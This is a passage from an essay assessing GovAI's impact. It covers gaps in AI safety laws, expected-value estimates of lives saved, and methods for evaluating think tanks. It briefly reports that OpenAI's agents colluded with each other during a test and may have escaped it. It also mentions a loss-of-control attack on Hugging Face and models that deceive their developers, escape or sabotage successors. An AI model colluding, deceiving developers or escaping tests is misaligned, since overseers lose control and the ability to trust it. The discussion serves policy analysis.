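Dafoe studied a more general version of Anthropic's problem before he worked on AI. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that history isn't simply the sum of what people try to achieve, because opposing efforts sometimes cancel each other out.

His main example is Japan, which was free to choose its technology only until a stronger power objected. For more than two centuries its rulers kept most foreigners out and, according to Dafoe, gave up firearms so completely that the country forgot how to make them. Historians doubt that it went that far, but Japan did fall well behind in military technology. In 1853 an American squadron with steamships and modern cannon arrived to force it to trade. Japan modernised within a few decades because its old way of life could no longer protect it.

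A developer that pauses alone is in a similar position but has much less time, because competitors can catch up in months and its investors and customers can leave at once. Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge is what Dafoe's theory predicts. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing down, but the Future of Life Institute notes that each would do so only if the other leading companies, including those in China, stopped at the same time and under terms that everyone could verify.

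Dafoe still sees some hope of steering technology. He thinks people should look for places where their influence will last, and that choices matter most before a society has invested heavily in one path. A country that has built its cities around cars, for example, can't easily switch to other transport. He adds that people often exaggerate how much past investment locks a society in, because the path it took was frequently the cheaper one anyway.

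Adopting a safeguard sooner can matter even if developers would eventually have adopted it anyway. Dafoe suggests that without safety researchers, the method of training chatbots on human ratings might have arrived perhaps two years later, once the market demanded it. A two-year delay would matter little for an invention like the bicycle, but if a safeguard against AI-assisted bioweapons were delayed that long, someone could try to make such a weapon in the meantime.

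Safety frameworks are a good test of both views. Anthropic published the first one in 2023, when few people were paying attention. According to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies later adopted similar policies, which then served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. A small early choice thus had large effects. But the laws mainly adopted the duties to assess risks, write a framework and report on it, which are easy for a developer to meet. The promise to stop work was the demanding part, and competition weakened it within three years.

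A law can also change the competition between companies. If every company that sells in Europe has to pay for the same tests, none loses European customers to a competitor that skips the tests. The law doesn't protect them from competitors that stay out of Europe, and it doesn't reduce the military rivalry between the United States and China. Dafoe's argument is therefore strongest against voluntary pledges by one company and much weaker against rules that cost little to follow and apply to a whole market.

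### Rules that companies obey and that still fail

Even full compliance doesn't guarantee less risk, because a rule can be based on a poor measure of risk. A developer could stay just below a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and still produce a model with similar abilities and dangers to one above it, by using better training data or letting the model reason for longer each time someone uses it.

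California's reporting duty has a similar gap. Developers must report a loss of control over a model, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. It might still count under another part of the definition, which covers models that deceive their developers in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe, but a company's lawyers could dispute that for months. A developer could therefore comply with the law without reporting the kind of warning that regulators most need.

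The EU's rules may miss the same accidents for a different reason. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the code of practice explicitly covers AI systems that collude with each other, which fairly describes what OpenAI's agents did. But the agents did this during a test, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't apply to models that are still being tested. A Commission official answered that it applies once a model escapes from the test and affects the European market, which would mean the law applies only after the safeguards have failed.

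Other rules give people a reason to hide what they know. This was Anthropic's other argument for rewriting its policy. The old policy called for very expensive protections or even a pause when a model reached a danger threshold, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. Publicity can have the same effect. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that if incident reports lead to hostile press coverage, developers may obscure important information and outside assessors may soften their conclusions.

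SB 53 may also discourage ambitious promises, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. Any company's lawyers would notice the risk of a fine. Anthropic dropped its pledge less than two months after the law took effect, but it gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law played a part.

Finally, a strict rule can push work to places where it is more dangerous. With invented numbers, let the total risk from AI work be 100. A new law halves the risk of the work it covers, but 30% of the work moves to developers outside its reach, where it is three times as risky as it was before the law. The total is then:

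0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 300 = 125.

In this example, the law raises the risk by a quarter even though everyone it covers obeys it. With these numbers, it reduces the risk only if less than a fifth of the work moves. Nobody has measured how much AI work moves in response to safety rules. The EU's law makes it harder to escape by moving a laboratory abroad, because it applies to anyone who sells in the EU.

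If the strictest duties begin when a company releases a model, the company can also avoid them by keeping its most capable model for its own researchers and using it to build the next one. Customers would be safer, but the model could still escape, sabotage its successor or help an employee cause serious harm. SB 53 and Anthropic's new risk reports both cover some internal use, so they target these risks better than rules that cover only release. Even so, in 2026 the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model widely inside the company before doing so, rather than afterwards.

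## Calculating the expected impact

An estimate of GovAI's expected impact has to combine estimates for every step from advice or training to better AI outcomes. Some of these have a little evidence behind them and others are guesses, so the result is not very reliable. The calculation is still useful because it shows which guesses affect the result most.

### A year of policy advice

For one year's policy work, the formula is:

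expected lives saved = A × L × S × H − B

- **A** is the chance that the advice changes a major decision by a government or developer.
- **L** is the chance that the institution carries out the change and keeps it long enough to matter.
- **S** is the share of the effect that nobody else would have achieved. If another organisation would have persuaded the same people, S is zero.
- **H** is the harm averted if all this works, measured in expected lives.
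- **B** is the expected harm from advice that makes things worse.

Every input in the following example is an assumption:

- A = 5%. This lies within the 1% to 10% range for a single serious recommendation. GovAI makes many recommendations a year, but only major decisions count here, and most of the changes that advice brings about are minor.
- L = 30%. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but the EU can now enforce its rules.
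- S = 50%. RAND, METR and others often recommend the same things as GovAI.
- H = 8 million lives. The change cuts the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, and 0.001 × 8 billion is 8 million.
- B = 0, for the moment.

The result is:

0.05 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 8,000,000 = 60,000 lives.

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, so each life saved would cost about $200. The best-documented health charities, such as those that distribute malaria nets, spend a few thousand dollars per life saved.

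The figure of 60,000 lives a year is an expected value, and GovAI would almost certainly not save that many people in any particular year. The chance that its advice leads to a lasting change that nobody else would have secured is 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.50, or 0.75%. That change would cut the risk of catastrophe by only a tenth of a percentage point, so one year's advice has about a 1 in 133,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Multiplying that chance by 8 billion people gives 60,000.

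A rule can also backfire, for instance by pushing work towards less careful developers. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rule raises the risk by as much as it was supposed to cut it. The expected benefit is then 80% of 60,000, or 48,000 lives, and the expected harm, B, is 20% of 60,000, or 12,000 lives. The net benefit is 36,000 lives, at a cost of about $330 per life. The net benefit falls to zero if the chance of backfiring is 50%. Above 50% it is negative, and GovAI would do more expected harm if it were more persuasive.

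### The people GovAI places

A parallel formula covers the fellowships:

expected lives saved = N × Y × C × L × S × H − B

N is the number of people the fellowships add to the field, Y is the number of years each of them stays in it, and C is the chance that one of them changes a major decision in a year of work. The other letters mean the same as before. N excludes fellows who would have entered the field anyway or who displaced someone equally good. S is still necessary, because an additional person may win an argument that a colleague would otherwise have won.

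On middling assumptions, the fellowships add about eight people a year, or 40 years of work if each stays for five. There is no evidence for the value of C, but the first example gives a rough guide. GovAI had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, so a 5% chance divided equally among them is 0.125% per person. If an additional person elsewhere has as much influence as an average GovAI employee, 40 years of work also give a 5% chance, and the fellowships save another 60,000 lives in expectation. If the fellowships only bring the eight people into the field a year earlier, the figure falls to 12,000.

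Adding the two results gives between 72,000 and 120,000 lives for the whole budget. But the sum counts some successes twice. If a former fellow at the AI Security Institute acts on a GovAI paper, the same decision can count towards both the fellowship and the paper.

### Why the last factor dominates

The table changes one assumption at a time in the example of policy advice, except in the row that weakens two.

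| Change to the example | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 | $200 |
| 20% chance that the rule does equal harm | 36,000 | $330 |
| Change lasts in 10% of cases, not 30% | 20,000 | $600 |
| Advice changes a major decision in 1% of cases, not 5% | 12,000 | $1,000 |
| 10% not replaceable, instead of 50% | 12,000 | $1,000 |
| Any two links ten times weaker | 600 | $20,000 |
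| Catastrophe would kill 80 million, not 8 billion | 600 | $20,000 |
| Risk falls by 0.0001 percentage points, not 0.1 | 60 | $200,000 |

There is at least some evidence about the first three factors, but nobody has measured how much any AI rule reduces the risk of a catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened.

A cut of 0.1 percentage points is more plausible if the risk was large to begin with. Someone who puts the risk at 10% only has to believe that the rule removes a hundredth of it, while someone who puts it at 0.1% has to believe that this one rule removes all of it. For anyone who puts the risk lower still, a cut of that size is impossible. Two people can agree on everything GovAI has done and still disagree by a factor of a thousand about how valuable its work is. The example also counts only people alive today. Including future generations would make the figure far larger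 without making it any better supported.

H would be less speculative if it were based on a narrower danger that someone has tried to quantify. Righetti, for example, estimates 12,000 additional expected deaths a year from AI-assisted bioterrorism. If a rule halved that danger, H would be 6,000 lives for each year the rule was in force. Over one year, GovAI's advice would be worth 0.0075 × 6,000, or 45 lives. Each would cost $264,000, over a thousand times as much as in the first example. If the rule lasted ten years, the cost per life would be about $26,000.

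Even $264,000 per death averted might be a good price for a government, since GovAI puts the damage from those 12,000 deaths at roughly $100 billion, or about $8 million per death. But a donor could save a life for much less by buying bed nets. The case that GovAI is an exceptionally good use of charitable money therefore depends mostly on catastrophes much larger than the one its own researcher modelled.

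### Ranges and linked factors

A single figure hides how uncertain the inputs are. Suppose that A, L and S could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and H by a factor of 100. The errors will probably not all point the same way. If they are independent, they combine through their logarithms:

√(0.30² + 0.30² + 0.30² + 2²) ≈ 2.07, and 10^2.07 ≈ 117.

The total could therefore be wrong by a factor of about 117 in either direction, so it could be anywhere from about 500 to 7 million lives. Knowing H exactly would narrow that factor to about 3, while knowing A, L and S exactly would narrow it only to 100.

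With ranges this wide, the average can also mislead. If 60,000 lives is the middle estimate, the ranges cover 90% of the possibilities, and the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve, then the average is about 4 million lives. But more than half of that average comes from impossible cases, in which a single rule cuts the risk by more than 100 percentage points. Anyone running such a calculation on a computer should set limits on the inputs and check which cases produce the total.

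Multiplying the factors' averages can also give the wrong answer because the factors depend on one another. Suppose half of GovAI's advice concerns cheap reporting duties, and has a 9% chance of changing a decision, which would cut risk by 0.01 points. The other half concerns expensive duties, such as stopping work on a dangerous model, and has a 1% chance of changing a decision, which would cut risk by 0.19 points. The averages are still 5% and 0.1 points, but the advice that officials accept most readily helps least, so the expected total is only about 17,000 lives.

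Dependence can also raise the total. Governments alarmed by an accident are more likely both to take advice and to enforce it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments are alarmed, with A at 9% and L at 55%, and a 50% chance that they are complacent, with A at 1% and L at 5%. The averages are again 5% and 30%, but the expected total rises to 100,000 lives. That is probably too high, because alarmed governments would also hear the same advice from many other people, which lowers S.

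### Sharing credit among organisations

Suppose a rule that would save 60,000 lives needs a group that can draft laws and at least one of two groups with technical expertise. All three take part. The rule would not exist without the drafters, so their counterfactual impact is 60,000 lives. Each technical group has no counterfactual impact, because the other would have been enough. If all three had been indispensable, each could have claimed 60,000 lives, and a donor who added up the claims would have counted 180,000.

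In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing credit so that the shares always add up to the total. It involves listing every order in which the groups could join and, for each order, crediting the group whose arrival makes the rule possible. Three groups can join in six orders. The drafters make the rule possible in four of them, and each technical group does so in one. The drafters therefore get credit for four-sixths of the lives saved, or 40,000, and the technical groups get credit for 10,000 each.

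Zero is the right figure for a donor who is deciding about one technical group and knows that the other will stay. But if each group has its own donor and both donors reason this way, both withdraw and the rule fails. Zvi (2025) similarly argues in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that donors who look only at what the next dollar achieves reward organisations for putting their most valuable work in danger and punish those that protect it. Zvi is a blogger who has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of GovAI's funders.

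In practice, nobody knows which groups were indispensable. Zvi, for example, thinks it is hard to say how much credit any particular source deserves for Britain's shift towards regulating the most capable models. In the formula, S already removes what others would have done, so an evaluator who also divides the result among the organisations involved discounts it twice.

### If the important decisions come soon

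A fellow needs time to find a job and more time to gain influence. If the decisions that matter most are only a few years away, training loses value compared with advice that people can use now.

Suppose that the important decisions are spread over the next three years and that each additional person needs one of those years to find a longer-term post. Each person then contributes two useful years instead of five, for a total of 16 years across eight people. With the other assumptions unchanged, the fellowships are worth 24,000 lives instead of 60,000. If the decisions are spread over ten years, all five years count, but a rule adopted today has to survive for longer, so suppose L falls from 30% to 10%.

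| Important decisions spread over | Fellowships | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 24,000 lives | 60,000 lives |
| Ten years | 60,000 lives | 20,000 lives |
| Equal chance of either | 42,000 lives | 40,000 lives |

Someone who is unsure about the timing has no strong reason to prefer one programme to the other on these numbers. Someone confident that the important decisions will come within three years should move money from fellowships to advice, and should favour advice to developers over advice on new legislation. A developer can change its own policy in weeks. New legislation may arrive too late, since the EU took more than five years to get from a proposed AI Act to enforceable duties for developers of general-purpose models.

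Short timelines matter less if GovAI's alumni are right that the fellowship advanced their careers by about one year. Eight people would then add eight years of work whether timelines are short or long, provided that the extra year comes before the important decisions. Short timelines also reduce the impact of experienced recruits less than that of graduates, since a former official may be useful within a month.

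Forecasts of AI progress have a poor record, which is a reason not to rely on a single timeline. In a study by GovAI, experts and forecasters expected some biology-related capabilities to arrive only after 2030, but AI models had already reached them.

Zvi chose not to prioritise talent development in his 2025 recommendations because he saw plenty of good direct work to fund and expected other donors to pay for training, not because of timelines. In favour of funding training, he argues that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic may soon have a great deal of money to donate, and that the field will need more people who can put it to use.

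### Whether to believe such a number

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) that donors should not act on calculations like these. He objected to multiplying several rough guesses and treating the product as the value of a donation, even if the guesses were as likely to be too low as too high.

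His simplest example is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. A beer-rating website he cites adjusts for small numbers of reviews by in effect giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. By that method, the first restaurant gets (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13, or about 3.97 stars, and the second gets 4.70.

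The extra reviews represent a prior, meaning what one would expect before seeing the particular evidence. For charities, Karnofsky uses a formula whose implications Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked out for GiveWell. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow bell curves, the adjusted value is:

(prior / p² + estimate / e²) / (1 / p² + 1 / e²)

Here p is the standard deviation of the prior and e is the standard deviation of the estimate's error, so the formula gives less weight to whichever is less certain, the prior or the estimate. For example, if the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 becomes 5 when the error also has a standard deviation of 1. It becomes about 0.1 when the error has a standard deviation of 10.

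This adjustment can make a larger claim count for less. In a puzzle known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an enormous number of people by magic if he doesn't get them. However unlikely the threat, he can name a number large enough for the expected harm to justify paying. Karnofsky assumes that a claim of X has an error of about X. The adjusted value is then X / (X² + 1), so for large claims it falls as the claim grows.

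He also criticises people who try to be cautious by dividing their estimate by an arbitrary number. The row in the table that makes two links ten times weaker is an example, since it divides the estimate by 100. That discount may be too large or far too small, because the right one depends on how rough the estimate is, how strong the prior is and how far apart the estimate and the prior are.

We can apply Karnofsky's formula to the logarithm of the estimate that GovAI saves a life for $200. For the prior, we assume that a good charity saves a life for $5,000, give or take a factor of ten, and we take the uncertainty in the $200 from the range calculated earlier. The adjusted cost is about $1,400 per life, or $3,200 if good charities differ only by a factor of about three. With either prior, GovAI still looks like a good use of money, but no longer 25 times as good as a health charity.

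A donor who compares many organisations has a further reason to adjust their estimates. The highest of several rough estimates is usually too high, because overestimates are more likely to come top. If ten charities are equally good and each estimate is typically off by a factor of ten, the best-looking one will appear about 35 times better than it is. Coverage Critic discusses this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) and is sceptical of the proposed solutions, including Karnofsky's.

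This adjustment requires a prior, and nobody can say what it should be. Karnofsky relies on intuition to set his prior for charities and admits that he can't state it as a number. David Barry, a reader of his article, showed how much the choice of prior matters. He took an estimate of $100 per life for treating a parasitic disease and assumed that it described the best 5% of charities doing that work. The typical charity would then spend $260 to save a life if cost per life varied tenfold across the middle 95% of these charities, and $4,500 if it varied ten-thousandfold.

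The philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of the donors' organisation Giving What We Can, commented under the article that Karnofsky had conflated two questions, whether to choose the option with the highest expected value and how to calculate that value. Ord agreed that a raw estimate needs adjusting. Someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next, because such scores are rare and partly due to luck. But he argued that donors should still choose the option with the highest expected value after the adjustment.

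Ord and Karnofsky also disagree about whether the prior should be a bell curve, which makes extreme values so rare that hardly any evidence can make them believable. Ord thinks a bell curve is wrong for cases like the mugging. Even health programmes don't fit it well, he says, since some do harm and others save so much money that their cost per life is close to zero. If a few projects are thousands of times better than average, a large claim deserves some weight even when the evidence is poor. The smallpox eradication campaign, for example, would have looked like an outlier on any prior based on ordinary charities.

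Another defence, from Strata of the World (2020), is that choosing the option with the highest expected value does the most good over many decisions. A donor who funds hundreds of unrelated long shots can expect a few to succeed. This defence is weaker for AI governance, where most of the long shots could fail together.

A chance of 1 in 133,000 is not absurdly small, since people fasten their seat belts against a smaller chance of death on each trip. But researchers have measured the risk of driving from millions of accidents, while the figure for GovAI is a product of guesses. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that people should be slower to act on a probability based on shaky reasoning than on the same probability based on solid reasoning.

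Karnofsky is right that nobody should quote $200 per life as GovAI's cost-effectiveness but, as Ord argues, this is a reason to correct the estimate rather than stop estimating. Karnofsky evidently did not think his argument ruled out grants for speculative work, since he later led Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest known funder.

### How donors have assessed GovAI

GovAI's main funder, Open Philanthropy, has published very little about how much good it expects its grants to do. It writes that the "aggregated judgments of our committee" determined the size of a $450,000 grant to bring three researchers to GovAI. Its note on a later grant of about $2.5 million says only that the money was for research and a supply of trained people. Good Ventures' *GovAI* (2025) records another $2.8 million in June 2025 for the same purpose. The funder may have private estimates, but the grants show outsiders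 only that it was satisfied enough to continue.

Giving What We Can says on *GovAI*, its page for prospective donors, that it has no information about GovAI's cost-effectiveness beyond the importance of the problem and a "reasonably promising approach". It does not evaluate individual charities itself and relies on specialist evaluators.

One of its researchers, Townsend (2021), wrote in *Research notes for "Beneficial artificial intelligence"* that he was most uncertain about whether, and how much, extra donations to GovAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI would reduce the risk. He was unsure how much anyone could do about the problem and how much a lack of money was holding these organisations back.

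Townsend's second doubt also applies to the formula, which divides GovAI's whole budget by its whole impact. This gives an average, but a donor needs to know what the next dollar adds. Suppose the last $1 million of GovAI's budget raises the chance of changing a major decision from 4.9% to 5%. That million accounts for 1,200 of the 60,000 lives, at about $830 each, which is four times the average cost. GovAI has since shown that it can spend much more money, but not whether the extra money achieves as much as the earlier money did.

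An individual donor who reviewed 28 organisations in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) placed GovAI among seven that he might fund if he had a lot more money. He put METR in the same group but would not fund CSET or the Horizon Institute. He preferred groups that campaign openly for strict limits on AI, and he regarded Open Philanthropy's support as mild evidence against a policy organisation.

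He had also written that GovAI worked mainly on technical alignment research. When a reader told him that it does far more policy work, he conceded that he had probably been wrong but did not reconsider the ranking, because he had other reasons for giving elsewhere. Other readers objected that policy organisations do much of their best work in private, where a reviewer can't see it. Another replied that organisations can't expect small donors to credit them for work they keep secret.

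Professional grant advisers have some access to that private work, but they don't turn it into figures either. Zvi sorts the organisations he recommends by high, medium or low confidence. He finds it very hard to tell which policy groups are effective, and believes most think tanks on most subjects are largely a waste of money. He therefore relies on track records and trusted contacts, and for some groups he vouches for successes he can't describe.

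Larks, who reviewed AI safety organisations for donors over several years, tried to compare what each had produced with what it had spent. He ended one review by admitting that he had "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science", and based his donations on subjective judgement.

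## Tests that could show whether the impact is real

GovAI and its funders could replace several of the guesses in that calculation with measurements. Few think tanks have tried this, partly because they find it hard and partly because nobody requires them to.

### How think tanks assess themselves now

For the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, Bressan and Hoxtell interviewed staff of 16 think tanks around the world (*Whose Bright Idea Was That?*, 2023). No interviewee claimed to have a universally useful measurement system, and most doubted at least some of the figures their own organisation collected. The think tanks most often counted website visits, downloads and social media followers.

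Such figures can understate or overstate impact. One think tank spent two years on a project whose recommendations hardly anyone seemed to read, but its representative said the incoming Biden administration adopted them. Another held a debate with an outsider candidate in a local election. The candidate won, but the think tank had no way of knowing whether the debate had helped.

A think tank that works on violent conflict has gone further by having its staff enter every publication and meeting in a database and rate whether it gave a decision-maker new knowledge, changed that person's opinion or led to action. These are the right questions, but the staff rate their own work.

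In Bressan and Hoxtell's framework, applications to a fellowship and requests for expert advice count as inputs, and former staff in government jobs count as an output. GovAI publishes these kinds of figures, which describe its reputation and reach. An evaluator would still have to find out whether any decision changed.

Only one of the 16 think tanks had ever hired outsiders to evaluate its impact, and it did so once. Cost is the likely reason. Bressan and Hoxtell heard of no donor that had commissioned such an evaluation. Some funders do investigate privately. A commenter from MATS writes under *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that Coefficient Giving, GovAI's main funder, has made several detailed studies of MATS's impact and published none of them.

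Think tanks also have reasons to avoid a serious test. Taylor recalls that some leaders in the £100 million programme for think tanks feared that a public assessment would damage their reputation and then their funding. GovAI would face the same risk, so its funders will probably have to pay for the tests and insist on publication.

### Comparing fellows with people who just missed a place

GovAI already has most of the data it needs to measure the effect of its fellowships. It assesses thousands of applicants, and those who just missed a place are probably almost as good as those who just got one. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters proposes that programmes look up where both groups work 18 months after the decision. Their jobs are usually listed on LinkedIn, so this avoids a problem with GovAI's alumni survey, whose results depended on who replied.

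The comparison is fair only if luck largely decides who ends up on which side of the line. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings typically changed by about 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. The researcher had first rated the two strongest performers "somewhat above average" and "below average".

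Comparing all winners with all losers would greatly overstate the effect of winning a grant. Across 14 science-funding programmes in Europe and North America, 26% of people who won an early-career grant went on to win a later-career one, against 15% of those who had been rejected. Among the 1,699 applicants close to the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

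GovAI's cohorts are too small for one year's comparison to show much. Suppose it compares 81 fellows with 81 near misses, and the fellowship raises the chance of being in a governance job from 40% to 60%. The comparison would find a statistically significant difference about 74% of the time. If the fellowship raises the chance from 50% to 60%, that falls to about 25%. GovAI's critics could easily mistake a non-significant result from so small a sample for proof that the fellowship does nothing.

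A test needs about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap. With 40 in each group, it would have only about a 45% chance of detecting even the 20-point gap. GovAI hosted 117 fellows in 2024 and 2025 combined, so it would have to pool several years of fellows, or join with programmes such as ERA and agree on a shared definition of success. It would need even more fellows if only some were close to the selection cutoff.

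GovAI could admit its clear favourites as usual and then draw lots for the last 20 places among 60 applicants it can hardly tell apart. Only chance would separate the 20 winners from the other 40, which would remove the remaining doubt about whether the two groups are alike. Collecting enough people would take several years, and supervisors might object to working with someone they had not chosen.

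Ryan Kidd of MATS opposes randomising admissions to his programme for this second reason and because he thinks AGI is only a few years away, so every cohort counts. His objection is reasonable, although a lottery among applicants with nearly equal ratings should do little harm if the ratings are as noisy as they seem. The objection doesn't apply to looking up past applicants, because that changes nobody's admission.

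Rejected applicants often go elsewhere. If a third of GovAI's near misses do another AI fellowship instead, the comparison measures what GovAI adds to a field that already has the other programmes. A donor deciding only whether to fund GovAI needs that figure. But Coefficient Giving supports several such programmes, and the comparison would understate their combined effect.

Privacy law makes the study harder but not impossible. GovAI collected the scores to choose fellows. Thomas-Walters says a programme that wants to reuse such scores for research needs either new consent from past applicants or a documented legal justification. It should also replace names with codes and not report on any individual. Asking for consent could bias the result, because rejected applicants who have left the field may not reply. A consent tick-box on the application form would avoid most of these problems in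 future rounds.

GovAI should publish its definition of a governance job before anyone looks at the data, and the person who classifies the jobs shouldn't know who was a fellow. An outside evaluator should have the right to publish the result, whatever it is. Otherwise GovAI could run the comparison privately and announce the result only if it was favourable.

None of this shows whether an equally good person would have filled the job if the fellow hadn't, which only employers know. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation that comes close to answering this, 80,000 Hours, which counted 15 placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate. An evaluator could ask hiring managers, within weeks of an appointment, how much weaker the runner-up was, and check a year later whether the runner-up had found another job in the field. This would give a rough figure at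 best, because managers like to believe they hired the best person and many will refuse to discuss other candidates.

A funder should lower its estimate if a pooled comparison finds a small gap with a narrow margin of error. The calculation for the 2025 cohort assumed a gap of 20 points and arrived at eight additional people. With a gap of 5 points and the same assumption about displacement, the number falls to two:

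81 × 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 2.

The value of the fellowships would then fall from 60,000 expected lives to about 15,000. A funder should also lower its estimate if employers mostly say the runner-up was just as good. But comparing accepted and rejected applicants would mainly show the effect on those near the admission cutoff. If most of the benefit comes from two or three outstanding fellows a year, the comparison would miss it, because GovAI admitted them easily and has no similar rejected applicants to compare them with.

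### Process tracing

Policy advice rarely allows a comparison like this. The EU, for example, wrote only one code of practice. Evaluators can instead use process tracing, in which they look for evidence of cause and effect within a single case. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Process Tracing* describes the method as particularly useful for intangible work such as supplying knowledge.

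The evaluator first lists every step by which the advice is supposed to have changed the decision, along with every other plausible explanation. She then works out what evidence each explanation would leave behind before looking for it. *Qualitative Methods* separates evidence that an evaluator needs to find to stay confident in the claim from evidence that she would love to find.

Suppose a ministry shortens its planned deadline for reporting AI accidents from 72 hours to 24 after a research centre recommends it. If the advice caused the change, the officials almost certainly had it before they wrote the new draft. Evaluators call checking whether they did a **hoop test**, because a causal claim must pass it to remain plausible. Passing proves little, since the officials may have had the advice and ignored it.

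A **smoking-gun test** looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain if the claim were false, such as an internal email that gives the centre's argument as the reason for the change, or a new draft that repeats an unusual mistake from the centre's paper. Finding no such email doesn't refute the claim, because the officials might have discussed the argument in person. BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, notes that evidence strong enough to confirm one explanation and rule out the others is rarely available.

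An article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) describes passing a hoop test as necessary for accepting a claim and passing a smoking-gun test as sufficient. Real evidence seldom fits these categories exactly, so it is better to work with probabilities.

The evaluator needs a starting probability. The experiment with Brazilian mayors offers a rough guide, because the session caused only about a quarter of the cases that would have looked like successes. Suppose, then, that the centre's claim to have changed the deadline starts at 20%. Suppose also that the evaluator would find the email half the time if the claim were true and 5% of the time if it were false. If she finds it, the probability becomes:

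(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 71%.

The table applies the same formula to both kinds of evidence. All the percentages for how often the evidence would turn up are assumptions.

| Evidence | Would turn up if the claim is true | Would turn up if it is false | Probability of the claim if found | If not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials had the advice before they changed the draft | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
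| An internal email gives the centre's argument as the reason | 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |

The answer depends heavily on the 5%. If officials often cite outside research to justify what they had already decided, the email might turn up 20% of the time even when the claim is false, and finding it would raise the probability only to 38%. The evaluator should write down these percentages before looking for the email, preferably with someone who doubts the claim. She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If two officials tell the same story because they have talked it over, the second account adds little evidence.

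Evaluators who hope for a good result tend to look for smoking guns and neglect hoop tests. Befani's *Practical solutions to common problems* advises searching just as thoroughly for evidence whose absence would count against the claim. This is especially important in AI governance, where many of the people qualified to evaluate GovAI have worked with it or share its funders.

People have used the method on comparable work. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* gives a campaign for universal health care in Ghana as an example. In 2021, EBA, a Swedish body that evaluates foreign aid, published an account of how the method developed, including an evaluation of policy influence with the International Institute for Environment and Development.

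Confidentiality is the main obstacle, because ministries and developers will not release most of their emails. TASO's *Process tracing* distinguishes evidence that is unavailable from evidence that contradicts a claim. Unavailable evidence limits how confident anyone can become. If the centre's advice arrived in time but nobody is allowed to search the ministry's emails, the probability stays at 28%. A search would raise it to about 80% if it found the email and lower it to about 17% if it did not.

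GovAI could give an evaluator its correspondence under a confidentiality agreement, and the evaluator could publish her conclusion without the documents. GovAI would have to hand over all of it, because if it chose which emails to show, a favourable one would be much weaker evidence. A centre that writes to hundreds of officials will get a few flattering replies whether or not it changed anything.

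A funder should not count a claimed success if the advice came after the decision, as happened with GovAI's main paper on compute thresholds. The funder should lower its estimate of the centre's influence if an evaluator with full access to the files on several decisions finds no trace of the advice in the officials' reasoning.

### Asking officials and comparing drafts

Officials can often explain a decision that the documents leave unclear. But if an evaluator asks whether GovAI's advice was helpful, a polite official will say yes. She should first ask where the 24-hour deadline came from and let the official name sources unprompted. She should also choose interviewees from the list of people who worked on the decision, because GovAI's own contacts are the officials most likely to think well of it.

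Later, the interviewer could show officials a list of ten organisations, including one or two that gave no advice on the subject, and ask which mattered. If officials credit the organisations that gave no advice as often as GovAI, their answers are not evidence of influence.

These interviews need to happen within months of a decision, because officials change jobs and forget, and people tend to remember a good idea as their own. Some officials will also hide an outside source because opponents could use it against their minister. So a centre that no official mentions may still have had some influence. But if interviews about ten decisions produced no unprompted mention of GovAI while other groups came up repeatedly, a funder should conclude that GovAI has less influence than the funder had thought.

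Comparing draft texts avoids these problems with memory and politeness. Bressan and Hoxtell suggest using software to compare a think tank's wording with government documents. The evaluator should run the same comparison on submissions from companies and other research groups, and concentrate on the passages that changed between drafts. If a changed passage resembles GovAI's proposal no more than it resembles five others, the match isn't evidence of GovAI's influence. Standard legal phrases will produce false matches, and the comparison may miss a good adviser's influence if officials adopt her ideas in their own words. Governments also rarely publish working drafts, though the EU did publish several versions of its code.

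All these methods look for a change in a particular decision. The Hewlett Foundation, which helped fund the large think tank programme that Taylor describes, argues that this is only one way research matters. Research can also change how officials think about a problem, which may affect dozens of later decisions without any of them being traceable to the research. For example, an official who learned from GovAI in 2024 to ask what a model can do before asking how large it is might keep doing so without remembering where the idea came from.

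The foundation advises think tanks to describe how well placed they are to influence people's thinking, but that shows their access rather than their influence. A better test would be to ask the same officials the same questions every year, such as which AI dangers they take most seriously and what evidence would change their minds. If officials who never dealt with GovAI changed their answers as much as those who did, a funder should stop counting a general change in opinion as GovAI's achievement.

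### A register that includes rejected advice

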